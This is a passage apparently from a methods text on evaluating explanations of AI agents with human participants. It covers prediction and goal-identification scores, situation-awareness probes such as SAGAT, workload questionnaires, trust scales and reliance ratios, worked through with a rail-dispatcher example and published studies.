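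The agent's creator knows what reward it received, but not necessarily what it learned, so researchers should check each item in the rubric against the agent's behaviour. Two people should independently mark a sample of the answers without knowing who saw explanations. But free description still favours people who write well, and participants can earn points by repeating phrases from the explanation, such as "it holds for late freight", without understanding them. This is a good reason to set prediction questions as well.

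### Weighting answers by confidence

A dispatcher who is wrong and certain is more dangerous than one who is wrong and hesitates, because the second may call a colleague. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, took this into account in a study of highway driving. People predicted a car's actions in four scenes, then did so again with an explanation, and rated their confidence each time. The score is

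score = Σ c′ᵢδ′ᵢ − Σ cᵢδᵢ

Here δᵢ is +1 if the answer to question i is right and −1 if it is wrong, and cᵢ is the person's confidence, from 0.2 (not confident) to 1 (extremely confident). The marks (′) denote answers given after the explanation. One person's results might look like this:

| Question | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, +0.6 | right, +0.8 | +0.2 |
| 2 | wrong, −0.8 | right, +0.6 | +1.4 |
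| 3 | wrong, −0.4 | wrong, −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | right, +0.2 | right, +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Total | −0.4 | +1.6 | **+2.0** |

Only one answer changed from wrong to right, which accounts for 1.4 of the 2.0 points. The other 0.6 came from greater confidence in answers that were already right. Someone else could score 2.0 without getting more answers right. For example, a person who answers all four questions correctly both times might go from a confidence of 0.4 on each (a total of 1.6) to 0.8 on two and 1 on the other two (3.6). A person who gets all four wrong both times would also score 2.0 if their confidence fell from 1 on each (−4) to 0.4 on two and 0.6 on the other two (−2).

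The score also doesn't reward people for reporting their confidence accurately. Someone who reports confidence c and has probability p of being right can expect c × (2p − 1) points on a question. They do best by claiming full confidence whenever p is above one half, even if they are only 60% sure, and as little as possible when p is below one half. Researchers who pay participants by this score would encourage them to exaggerate.

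The driving questions had five options, so a guess made with confidence c is right one time in five and earns −0.6c on average. Four guesses at a confidence of 0.6 give an average total of −1.44. If a confusing explanation lowers the person's confidence to 0.2, the total rises by 0.96 points to −0.48, even though the person is still guessing. Tambwekar and Gombolay also counted correct answers without weighting them by confidence, and any study that uses the score should report these counts.

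It should also report the accuracy expected from guessing. An accuracy of 53% is good with four options but close to worthless with two. A simple adjustment puts different tests on one scale:

adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On this scale, 53% correct with four options becomes 37%, while 60% correct with two options becomes 20%. A negative result means people did worse than guessing, which can happen when an explanation or their own intuition misleads them.

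### A goal identification study with four explanations

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested 100 people online with four Ms. Pac-Man agents. One agent earned a reward for every dot it ate. Another earned rewards for eating ghosts and the energy pills that temporarily make them edible. A third earned a reward for every step it survived. The fourth lost reward for every step it survived, so it learned to die quickly.

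For each question, participants saw one moment of a game with an explanation and picked which of the four goals they thought the agent was pursuing. Everyone answered four questions with each type of explanation, in random order, which gave 400 answers per type. The last row of the table shows what guessing would produce.

| Explanation | Correct answers | People with 3 or 4 right out of 4 | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
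|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in the agent's training | 53.0% | 44 | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 8 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 3.23 |
| Guessing | 25% | 5 | |

With 400 independent answers, guessing would usually give between 21% and 29% correct. Answers based on the next-action descriptions and saliency maps were therefore no more accurate than guessing, and only answers based on the videos were more accurate than guessing for every goal.

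The mistakes help explain these averages. With videos, people identified the agent that hunted energy pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time but the dot-eater only 40.5% of the time, often mistaking it for the hunter. This mistake is understandable because an agent that eats dots also runs into energy pills.

When shown expected rewards, people recognised the agent that tried to die in 50.5% of cases. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign. Accuracy for the other three goals averaged about 30%, so this one easy question raised the overall figure to 34.9%.

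With next-action descriptions, people did best on the survival agent, with 46.5% correct. But they chose survival in 144 of the 400 answers when it was correct in only 100, and a popular answer will often be right by luck. Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to believe an agent was trying to survive or eat dots, rather than trying to die.

With saliency maps, however, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, people most often thought that the agent trying to die was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues think that the maps highlighted features that people associate with other goals. Someone who sees a bright patch over some dots may infer that the agent is trying to eat them, but the map shows only that the dots affected its choice.

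Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers with saliency maps, and 24% of those answers were right. With next-action descriptions they were confident in 220, of which 28% were right, and the very confident answers did worse than the unconfident ones. Only with videos did accuracy generally rise with confidence, from 31% for unconfident answers to 60% for very confident ones. (Five very unconfident answers broke the pattern, with four of them right.)

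People's overall ratings of their understanding also did not reliably reflect their accuracy. They rated their understanding about the same with videos as with next-action descriptions, although their accuracy differed by 24 percentage points. They gave expected rewards the lowest ratings, but their accuracy with them was the second highest.

The study compares explanations with one another but has no group that watched the agents without an explanation. This matters most for the videos, which did best, because a video of the agent playing is close to what an operator sees without any explanation. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain description of the next action can sometimes serve as a no-explanation baseline. If the next-action descriptions are treated as that baseline here, the videos improved accuracy a lot and the saliency maps didn't improve it at all. But the videos also showed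 more of the agent's behaviour, which may explain their advantage.

Towers and colleagues list other weaknesses. Four questions per explanation are too few to learn much about any one person, the survey had no attention checks after the introduction, and the agents sometimes made moves that didn't suit their goals.

### What ratings are still good for

Explanations can raise people's confidence without improving their understanding, or the reverse. In *ACTER* (2024), participants studied examples of car crashes that a different earlier action could have prevented. One group saw which action to change and what to do instead, while the other saw only which action to change. When later asked how new crashes could have been prevented, both groups were right about 42% of the time, but the first was significantly more confident. In the Frogger study, by contrast, the better clips improved people's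 choices but not their confidence or satisfaction. Huber and colleagues also found that people who understood more were no more satisfied.

People overestimate how well they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in people who used explained predictions of loan risk, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it.

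People also change their standards as they learn. Most participants in *Better Together?* (2024) gave their understanding the same rating before and after seeing explanations, yet said in interviews that it had improved. The explanations had shown them how much more there was to know. A dispatcher who rates her understanding four out of five both before and after training may therefore still have learned something.

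Ratings are still worth collecting alongside test results. People's confidence in each answer shows whether they know when they might be wrong, and Gyevnar and Towers warn that firmly held false beliefs can leave someone worse off than having no explanation. Ratings also help indicate whether operators will use a display. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, the expected rewards gave people some usable information, but many found them hard to follow, which is a reason to try redesigning the display before discarding it.

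Participants' own comments can explain a poor result. The remark about the indecisive frog suggested that the clip was badly chosen. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, several participants wrote that the explanations confused them or that they were unsure what to do in the survey, so some of their wrong answers may be due to unclear instructions.

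## Measuring situation awareness

Prediction and goal-identification tests measure what people know about an agent, and participants can usually take them at their own pace. A dispatcher also has to track trains that keep moving while she reads an explanation. Situation awareness tests measure whether she knows what is happening at a particular moment, what it means and what will happen next.

### Awareness of the traffic and of the agent

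In 1995 the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. For example, a dispatcher at a rail junction perceives that a freight train is late, comprehends that it now needs the single track at the same time as a passenger train, and projects that the track will be free in four minutes.

An agent gives her something else to keep track of. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, apply the same levels to the AI system:

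- Explanations for perception tell people what the system did or is doing, such as holding the passenger train.
- Explanations for comprehension tell them why, and how the action serves the system's goals. Here the agent is keeping the single track free to limit the total delay.
- Explanations for projection tell them what the system will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, or what would have to change for it to act differently. For example, the agent would have sent the passenger train on if the freight train had been ten minutes further away.

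A dispatcher who knows why the agent held this train may still be unable to predict whether it would hold for a late passenger train.

SAFE-AI starts from the information each person needs for their job. In Sanneman and Shah's example, a rover explores another planet while an engineer monitors its health and a scientist monitors its search for water. Each sees only the information relevant to their role, because too much information can make them perform worse. Sanneman and Shah also stress that awareness of the AI is only part of situation awareness.

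An older framework, the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014, sets out what an agent should show the people working with it. The model groups the agent's goals, plans and current actions under perception, its reasoning and constraints under comprehension, and its predicted outcomes and uncertainty under projection. Later experiments in military settings suggested that people understood and predicted agents better when displays covered more of these levels.

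According to Sanneman and Shah, the model doesn't cover some details of machine-learning systems, such as which input features they rely on and how sensitive their output is to each. People are most likely to want these details after a failure. If the agent sends a train towards a blocked line, its plan, constraints and predicted arrival time may all look reasonable. Investigators would want to know whether the agent's input included the blockage, and whether that information would have changed its decision. This omission matters less for a dispatcher in the middle of a shift, who has no time for a sensitivity analysis. Sanneman and Shah regard the two frameworks as complementary.

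The frameworks also differ on where goals belong. Chen and colleagues place them under perception, while Sanneman and Shah place them under comprehension. Two studies that both report better comprehension may therefore have measured different things, so researchers should publish the questions they ask participants.

### SAGAT, step by step

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, compares what people believe about a simulated situation with its actual state. For a control room, the procedure looks like this:

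1. The researchers list what the operator needs to know. They start with the operator's goals, work out which decisions each goal requires, and then note what information each decision needs at all three levels.
2. They turn the list into questions that the simulator's records can answer.
3. Participants practise the task, with a few freezes so that they know what to expect.
4. During the test, the researchers freeze the simulation at a random moment and blank every display, including the explanation.
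5. Participants answer a selection of the questions from memory, and nobody tells them whether they are right.
6. The displays come back and the simulation continues from where it stopped.
7. The researchers mark the answers against the state of the simulation at the freeze.

Suppose the simulation freezes at 14:20. The agent is holding the passenger train for the late freight train. Two junctions away, a train has broken down on the eastern line. The breakdown is visible on the dispatcher's track display, but the agent's slow data feed has not registered it. Six questions might look like this, with the right answers in italics:

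| Level | About the traffic | About the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which line, if any, is blocked? *The eastern line* | What does the agent recommend for the passenger train? *A hold* |
| Comprehension | Which trains, if any, can't reach their next station? *The 14:10 express* | Which train is the agent making way for? *The late freight train* |
| Projection | When will the freight train clear the single track? *14:24, give or take a minute* | What will the agent recommend for the next train due on the eastern line? *Carrying on* |

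The words "if any" matter, because a question such as "Where is the broken-down train?" would reveal that there is one.

The projection questions are the hardest to mark. What happens after the freeze depends partly on what the dispatcher does next, so the researchers should run a copy of the simulation forward under the current plan. If the simulation includes chance events, they can run it many times and accept a range of answers. To find the agent's next recommendation, they should run the policy on the data it will receive, including the outdated feed. A dispatcher who answers "stop, because the line is blocked" has described what the agent ought to do rather than what it will do with outdated data.

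Each correct answer earns one point. Suppose one dispatcher correctly answers all three questions about the agent but only one about the traffic, while a colleague answers one about the agent and all three about the traffic. Both score four out of six, although only the colleague is sure to know about the blocked line. Researchers should therefore report the agent and traffic scores separately, with each broken down by level. Sanneman and Shah recommend a SAGAT-like test that asks only about the AI's behaviour. Such a test suits a developer who wants to know whether people understood an explanation, but the first dispatcher would get full marks on it despite missing two questions about the traffic.

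Freezing a simulation a few times to ask questions gives only a rough measure of one person's situation awareness. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), participants supervised two unmanned ground vehicles in a simulation that froze five times per run for one question each on perception, comprehension and projection. Each level's score is therefore based on five answers. For someone who knows the answer 60% of the time, the standard error of that score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), or 22 percentage points. That may be precise enough to compare large groups, but not to certify an individual dispatcher.

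The same study used SAGAT before and after participants reviewed parts of their first run. This design suits explanations given in a debriefing, since it tests whether people are more aware the next time they do the task.

### The cost of a freeze, and the alternatives

SAGAT interrupts the operator's work by freezing the task to measure awareness. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, call it highly intrusive and cite research in which interruptions harmed performance, raised stress and made failure more likely. They therefore measured awareness in one experiment and teamwork in another. Sanneman and Shah are more favourable, citing a review that found SAGAT more sensitive and less intrusive than other measures, although Endsley, who invented SAGAT, wrote that review. Researchers can check whether freezes affect performance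 by running some sessions without them and comparing the results.

SAGAT also relies on memory. An experienced dispatcher may not remember a train's position because she can quickly find it on the screen, but SAGAT blanks the screen before the questions, so her failure to recall the position is scored as a lack of awareness. After the first freeze, participants may also start watching for whatever the questions covered, which is a reason to vary them. The method works only in a simulator because researchers can't freeze real trains.

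Real-time probes question operators without freezing the task. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), a researcher asks whether the operator is ready for a question, then asks it while she keeps working with the displays on. The researcher records whether the answer is right and how long it took. An operator who knows the answer, or knows where to find it, should respond quickly. The time she takes to say she is ready is a rough sign of how busy she is.

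However, a slow answer can mean that the dispatcher was talking to a driver, not that she had lost track of the traffic. The question can also alert her to something she had missed, such as the blocked line, and so improve the performance that the researchers wanted to observe. When a study compares explained and unexplained policies and the explanation stays on the screen, the explained group can read answers from it, so a fast response may show only that the text was easy to find.

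A question about the situation can also be part of the task. In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024), participants and a simulated mission computer answered the same question before considering a landing trajectory. Comparing the answers shows whether the person and the AI agree, but they may both be wrong. The mission computer was right 60% of the time and failed in certain weather conditions, so the experiment could also test whether people learned when not to believe it.

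Self-rating is the cheapest method. After a session with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate ten aspects of it from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands of the situation, such as its complexity. Four concern the attention they could supply, such as their concentration and spare capacity, and three concern their understanding. The score is

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

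SART needs no simulator and doesn't interrupt anyone, but people can't report what they failed to notice. Suppose a dispatcher who saw a breakdown rates her understanding at 15, the demands on her attention at 12 and her supply of attention at 16. Her score is 15 − (12 − 16) = 19. A colleague who missed the breakdown had a calmer shift, so he rates the demands at 8 but gives the same ratings otherwise. He scores 23, even though he was less aware of the situation.

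The formula also mixes awareness with workload. An explanation that made the job feel easier would raise the score even if operators knew no more about the traffic. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) classes SAGAT and SPAM as objective measures and SART as subjective. SART is useful for finding out how aware people think they are, and a high SART rating with a low SAGAT score would suggest overconfidence.

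### An experiment with a Minecraft robot

Paleja and colleagues used SAGAT to test whether explanations improve awareness. In Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building with them, a person and a robot worked together on a house. The robot collected resources and made parts, but only the person could build. The 48 participants in the awareness experiment only watched recorded or live play.

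 Each of them saw about ten minutes of it under each of three conditions, in random order:

- With no explanation, they saw the game through the eyes of both the person and the robot.
- With status text, they also saw a short phrase giving the current output of the robot's policy.
- With a decision tree, they also saw the whole policy, with the branches currently in use highlighted.

The game froze every two minutes for multiple-choice questions, three for each level of situation awareness. Perception questions covered the current state and actions of the person and the robot. Comprehension questions covered what the robot could do and which features of the situation its policy used. Projection questions covered what the robot would do next, what it would do if the inputs changed, and what inputs would produce a desired action.

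Explanations made no significant difference to perception, presumably because both views of the game already showed what was going on. Both kinds of explanation improved comprehension (p < 0.05 for status text and p < 0.001 for the tree). Only the tree significantly improved projection over no explanation (p < 0.05). This doesn't establish that the tree was better than the status text for projection, because the status text's effect may have narrowly missed significance.

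The effect on comprehension was more consistent than the effect on projection. For comprehension, χ²(2) = 34.2 with 48 people, which corresponds to a Kendall's W of 34.2 / (48 × 2) = 0.36. W ranges from 0, when people's scores rank the three conditions in no consistent order, to 1, when everyone's scores rank them identically. For projection, F(2, 94) = 4.01, so the conditions accounted for about 8% of the variation left after removing overall differences between people.

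Most of these questions concerned the robot, so the results are mainly evidence about awareness of the agent and don't show that explanations helped anyone keep track of the house. The comprehension questions also favoured the tree, which displays the features that the policy uses. Participants who saw the tree had to remember those features once the screen went blank, but people in the control condition could only infer them from the robot's behaviour.

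Participants who only watched were also free to study the explanation. In the teamwork experiment, people had to build while the explanation was on the screen, and it slowed the experienced players down. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) has a similar limitation. It used SAGAT online and found that explanations improved awareness over a control condition, with no significant differences among three levels of explanation. But the drives lasted only 30 to 45 seconds and participants had nothing else to do, so they could watch the road throughout.

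The other major limitation is that the Minecraft robot had not learned its policy. Paleja and colleagues designed its decision trees by hand, gave each one only four possible outcomes, and adjusted them after a pilot study with 30 people. The tree on the screen was therefore completely faithful to the robot's policy and small enough to read. A tree that describes a learned network is often larger or only approximately right.

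An accurate status message can still be a poor guide to what a learned policy will do next. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had 38 people play Overcooked-AI with an agent that chose a subtask, such as fetching an onion, at every time step. Some participants received text or spoken messages about the current subtask. The messages reported the agent's actual choice, but the agent could choose differently a moment later. One participant complained that the agent announced one subtask and then carried out another. Fernandes and Sardinha did not use SAGAT, but the complaint suggests that status messages could make projection worse when a policy changes its choices quickly.

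### Measuring workload

A dispatcher who is reading an explanation has less attention for the trains. Mental workload is the relationship between the mental resources a task demands and those a person has available. Explanations can raise workload by giving people more to read, or lower it by saving them from working out what the agent is doing. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a literature review, describes cases in which explanations increased cognitive load or slowed people down, while *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* associates heat-map explanations with lower workload.

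The most common measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people complete after a task. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, performance and frustration. In the original version, people also compare the scales in pairs to show which contributed more to their workload, and these choices set each scale's weight in the average. Raw TLX omits this step and takes the unweighted mean.

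Suppose a dispatcher rates mental demand at 70 out of 100, physical demand at 10, time pressure at 60, effort at 60, poor performance at 40 and frustration at 30. Her Raw TLX score is the average of the six ratings, 270 / 6 = 45. If an explanation raised mental demand by 12 points and changed nothing else, her score would rise by only 2 points. Studies of explanations should therefore report the six ratings as well as the average.

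Researchers also have to check which way each scale runs. *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) uses a version in which people rate how successful they think they are. If a higher number means more success, the researcher has to reverse the rating before averaging, or a good performance will raise the workload score.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people who received explanations reported significantly lower workload on Raw TLX than those who didn't, although both groups took about the same time. Fernandes and Sardinha found almost no difference between text and speech, with mental demand averaging 3.1 for text and 3.2 for speech on a seven-point scale. But with 14 people in the text group and 10 in the speech group, they could reliably detect only differences of at least 1.12 standard deviations.

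A low rating can also mean that people ignored the explanation. Several participants in the text group didn't notice the messages until later sessions. The messages appeared for four seconds in a bar at the bottom of the screen, and one participant said they had been looking at the middle. Unread text takes no attention, so researchers should record whether participants noticed it before concluding that it was easy to use.

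A secondary task gives a more direct measure of spare attention. For instance, researchers could time how quickly dispatchers acknowledge routine radio calls while supervising the agent. If responses slow down whenever an explanation appears, the explanation is taking up attention, even if people rate their workload as unchanged. The calls add work, so both groups need the same ones. Sanneman and Shah recommend using NASA-TLX together with performance measures of this kind.

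Measuring workload and awareness in the same experiment helps explain a change in performance. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* reports that more advanced explanations were particularly helpful for diagnosing spacecraft faults when the diagnosis was uncertain. The researchers assessed performance, trust, reliance, satisfaction and confidence, so their results don't show whether people did better because they knew more about the state of the spacecraft.

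In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) compared types of explanation in a simulator where the situation kept changing. They assessed performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. By measuring both workload and situation awareness, researchers can distinguish an explanation that lowers workload by making the situation easier to follow from one that lowers it because people have stopped checking the situation for themselves. Awareness should hold steady or rise in the first case and fall in the second.

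## Measuring trust and reliance

The dispatcher who approved a bad recommendation after forty good ones relied on the agent too much, yet researchers have often counted greater reliance as a success. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) that most earlier work tried to maximise how much of a system's advice people follow, which makes sense only if the advice is nearly always right.

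### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is. The human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See coined the term "trust calibration" in 2004. Too much trust leads people to accept wrong advice (over-reliance), and too little leads them to reject right advice (under-reliance). Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, add that people may need to actively distrust a system that performs badly. An explanation can therefore succeed by lowering trust in such a system.

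Suppose 19 of an agent's 20 recommendations are correct in normal weather, but only 12 of 20 are correct in snow. Before each block of 20, researchers could ask a dispatcher how many she expects to be correct. If she says 18 both times, she is off by one in normal weather and by six in snow. An explanation that lowers her estimate for snow to 13 improves her calibration.

A trust rating, such as 5 out of 7, can't be checked against a correct value, so researchers who use ratings need to test agents with at least two levels of reliability. Explanations have improved calibration if trust rises in the good agent and falls in the bad one, but they have only made people more trusting if it rises by the same amount in both.

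This kind of calibration is possible only if the failures follow a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which people can learn to spot. If an agent is right 90% of the time and its errors are random, a dispatcher who is right 80% of the time should always follow it, and no explanation can improve on that. The agent's slow data feed causes systematic errors, which the dispatcher can learn to catch by checking her own display.

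### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire in research on people and AI is one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. People rate 12 statements about the system from 1 to 7. Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five express distrust. Some researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 into one score, while others report trust and distrust separately.

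Two operators with different views of an agent can get the same single score. Suppose one dispatcher gives every trust statement a 6 and every distrust statement a 4, because she likes the agent's routing but distrusts its data feed. A 4 stays a 4 when reversed, so her score is (7 × 6 + 5 × 4) / 12 = 5.17. A colleague with milder views averages 5 for trust and 2.6 for distrust, which becomes 5.4 when reversed. His score is (7 × 5 + 5 × 5.4) / 12, also 5.17. The single score hides her distrust of the feed, which would protect her if the feed failed.

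Scharowski and colleagues tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated them. A single score fit the answers poorly, and the fit became acceptable only when trust and distrust were scored separately. Studies that report a single score may therefore have combined these two attitudes.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues proposed a trust scale for explainable AI in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They reviewed earlier trust scales and left out questions that applied only to a particular device or experiment. Their scale is meant for people with considerable experience with the system, so it suits dispatchers who have worked with an agent for a month better than volunteers who first used it ten minutes ago. Researchers usually give the questionnaire once, at the end of a study, so the results don't show how trust changed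 after an error.

Questionnaires are still useful where researchers can't stage errors, for instance with air traffic controllers on duty. But trust ratings, like self-rated understanding, can diverge from behaviour. A dispatcher may follow an agent she distrusts because she has no time to work out an alternative, or override a particular hold by an agent she generally trusts.

### Agreement, switching, overriding and time

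Behavioural measures record what people do with the advice. Two common ones, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines them, are:

agreement fraction = decisions that match the advice / all decisions

switch fraction = decisions changed to match the advice / decisions where the person first disagreed

Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found each measure in eight of them. Agreement has the further problem that a dispatcher who independently reaches the same decision as the agent counts as agreeing with it, although she may have ignored it.

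Researchers can instead count how often people follow right advice and how often they override wrong advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that explanations have rarely brought the expected benefits on these measures. Researchers need to keep the two counts separate because, when advice is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise the overall share of appropriate decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised that share by 2.1 percentage points for one form of advice and 3.8 for another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance, so the overall gain was not evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

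If a policy acts until somebody stops it, it also matters how long the operator takes to override it after the first visible sign of an error. Suppose a train is heading for a blocked line and the dispatcher has 30 seconds before it passes the last signal. Without explanations, eight of ten dispatchers stop the train, in 20 seconds on average. With explanations, five of ten stop it, in 12 seconds on average. The explained group looks faster, but its average leaves out the five dispatchers who never acted.

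Researchers should report the share of operators who intervened in time, or use survival analysis, which includes those who never intervened. They also need scenarios without AI errors so they can count false alarms.

### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. To measure it, Schemmer and colleagues have people make a first judgement, see the system's advice and then make a final decision. Without the first judgement, researchers can't tell whether someone made a mistake because of bad advice or would have made it anyway.

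Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the first judgement was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which the first judgement was right and the advice was wrong:

RAIR = cases where the person switched to the right answer / all cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice

RSR = cases where the person kept the right answer / all cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice

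Both measures range from 0 to 1, with 1 being ideal. They leave out cases in which the person and the system agreed from the start, because nobody can tell who was relying on whom in those cases.

Suppose dispatchers make 100 decisions about whether to hold a train or let it carry on, first without explanations of the agent's advice and then, on a comparable set, with them. The figures are invented:

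| First judgement | Agent's advice | Cases | Right in the end, unexplained | Right in the end, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | **78** | **78** |

RAIR rises from 50% (10/20) to 75% (15/20), while RSR falls from 80% (8/10) to 30% (3/10). Accuracy stays at 78% because the five extra right decisions cancel the five extra wrong ones. The agreement fraction rises from 82% to 92% and the switch fraction from 40% to 73%. A study that measured only those two fractions would report that explanations had made people rely on the agent more, but would miss the five extra wrong decisions.

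The two kinds of error may also differ in severity. If the network loses 4 minutes when an operator rejects right advice and 15 when an operator accepts wrong advice, the explanations save 5 × 4 = 20 minutes and lose 5 × 15 = 75, a net loss of 55 minutes at the same accuracy.

The ratios also show whether people can tell good advice from bad. Someone who switches in 40% of disagreements, whatever the quality of the advice, will have a RAIR of 40% and an RSR of 60% on average. For anyone who switches indiscriminately, the two add up to 100%, so a simple measure of discrimination is

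discrimination = RAIR + RSR − 1

In the example, it falls from 0.30 to 0.05. With explanations, the dispatchers have almost stopped distinguishing between right and wrong advice.

Schemmer and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person and the system together do better than either alone. The dispatchers would fail this standard in both conditions. Their first judgements were right 70% of the time and their final decisions 78%, but the agent alone would have been right 80% of the time.

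In their own experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier. Half of them also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the classifier. The classifier was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose 16 reviews, eight of which it got wrong. Highlighting the words raised RAIR from 30% to 39% (p = 0.05), while RSR went from 72% to 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the measure above, discrimination rose from 0.01 to 0.08, still close to zero. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so the ratings did not reflect the change in behaviour.

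Other experiments have found trade-offs closer to the one in the invented example. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than highlighted features did, but a lower RSR than no explanation. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave diagnostic cases to 257 medical students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

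The content of an explanation can change how much people rely on an AI system's answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the system listed its sources, both of which gave them something to check.

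A good operator working with a good agent produces few cases for either ratio, and RAIR is undefined if nobody's first judgement is wrong when the advice is right. Asking for a first judgement may also change behaviour, since people who have committed to an answer may defend it. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for one, but in a control room the recommendation often arrives before the operator has formed a view.

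### Auditing drone alerts with a dashboard or a chatbot

Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, measured trust, agreement, switching and both ratios in one experiment. Their classifier combined many decision trees to detect cyberattacks on drones. The 57 participants, who had experience with AI or machine learning, each judged the same 20 past alerts before and after using their assigned interface. The classifier was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six.

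One group saw only the AI's verdicts. A second group used a dashboard that showed the measurements behind each verdict and what would have changed it, and let people try out changes themselves. The third group asked questions of a language model that drew on the same explanations.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switch fraction | 31% | 57% | 57% |
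| RAIR | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| RSR | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

All five measures differed significantly across the three groups. Accuracy was higher with explanations, but the gain depends partly on the mix of alerts. The classifier was right 70% of the time, so people could reach 70% accuracy by accepting every verdict. The chatbot group scored barely above 70%, and the dashboard group scored four points above it.

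The fall in RSR is worrying. With the chatbot, people who had been right switched to a wrong verdict about nine times in ten. The discrimination measure is negative in all three groups (−0.08, −0.21 and −0.41), which means that people switched more readily to wrong verdicts than to right ones. The study included confident but wrong verdicts by design, and these may have been especially persuasive.

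This did not show in the trust ratings, which averaged 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the chatbot. People rated the chatbot's explanations slightly higher (4.10 against 3.90). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the verdicts easier to accept without checking the data.

It remains uncertain whether a chatbot is worse than a dashboard, because the researchers tested for differences among the three groups together but not between the two kinds of explanation. Each person's RSR is also based on six cases at most, and on fewer if they initially misjudged any of the wrong alerts. The evidence that explanations of some kind reduced self-reliance is stronger than the evidence about which kind reduced it more.

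### Explanations from language models

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with science and engineering students. Two used visual puzzles in which people pick the shape that completes a pattern. The AI advice came from a language model or from an image-recognition network trained on such puzzles.

In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation did not improve accuracy further, which was then 48.8%, but it raised average confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the AI's answer, and 3.81 after the explanation.

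In the second experiment, the researchers divided 100 students into five groups of 20. One group worked alone, one saw the AI's answers, and the other three saw the answers with either a language model's explanation, a heat map or the probability that the AI gave to each option. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six of ten. They measured error recovery, the share of wrong AI answers for which the person chose the right one instead. Unlike RSR, this measure doesn't require people to answer before they see the AI's answer, but it also counts people who would have failed the puzzle alone.

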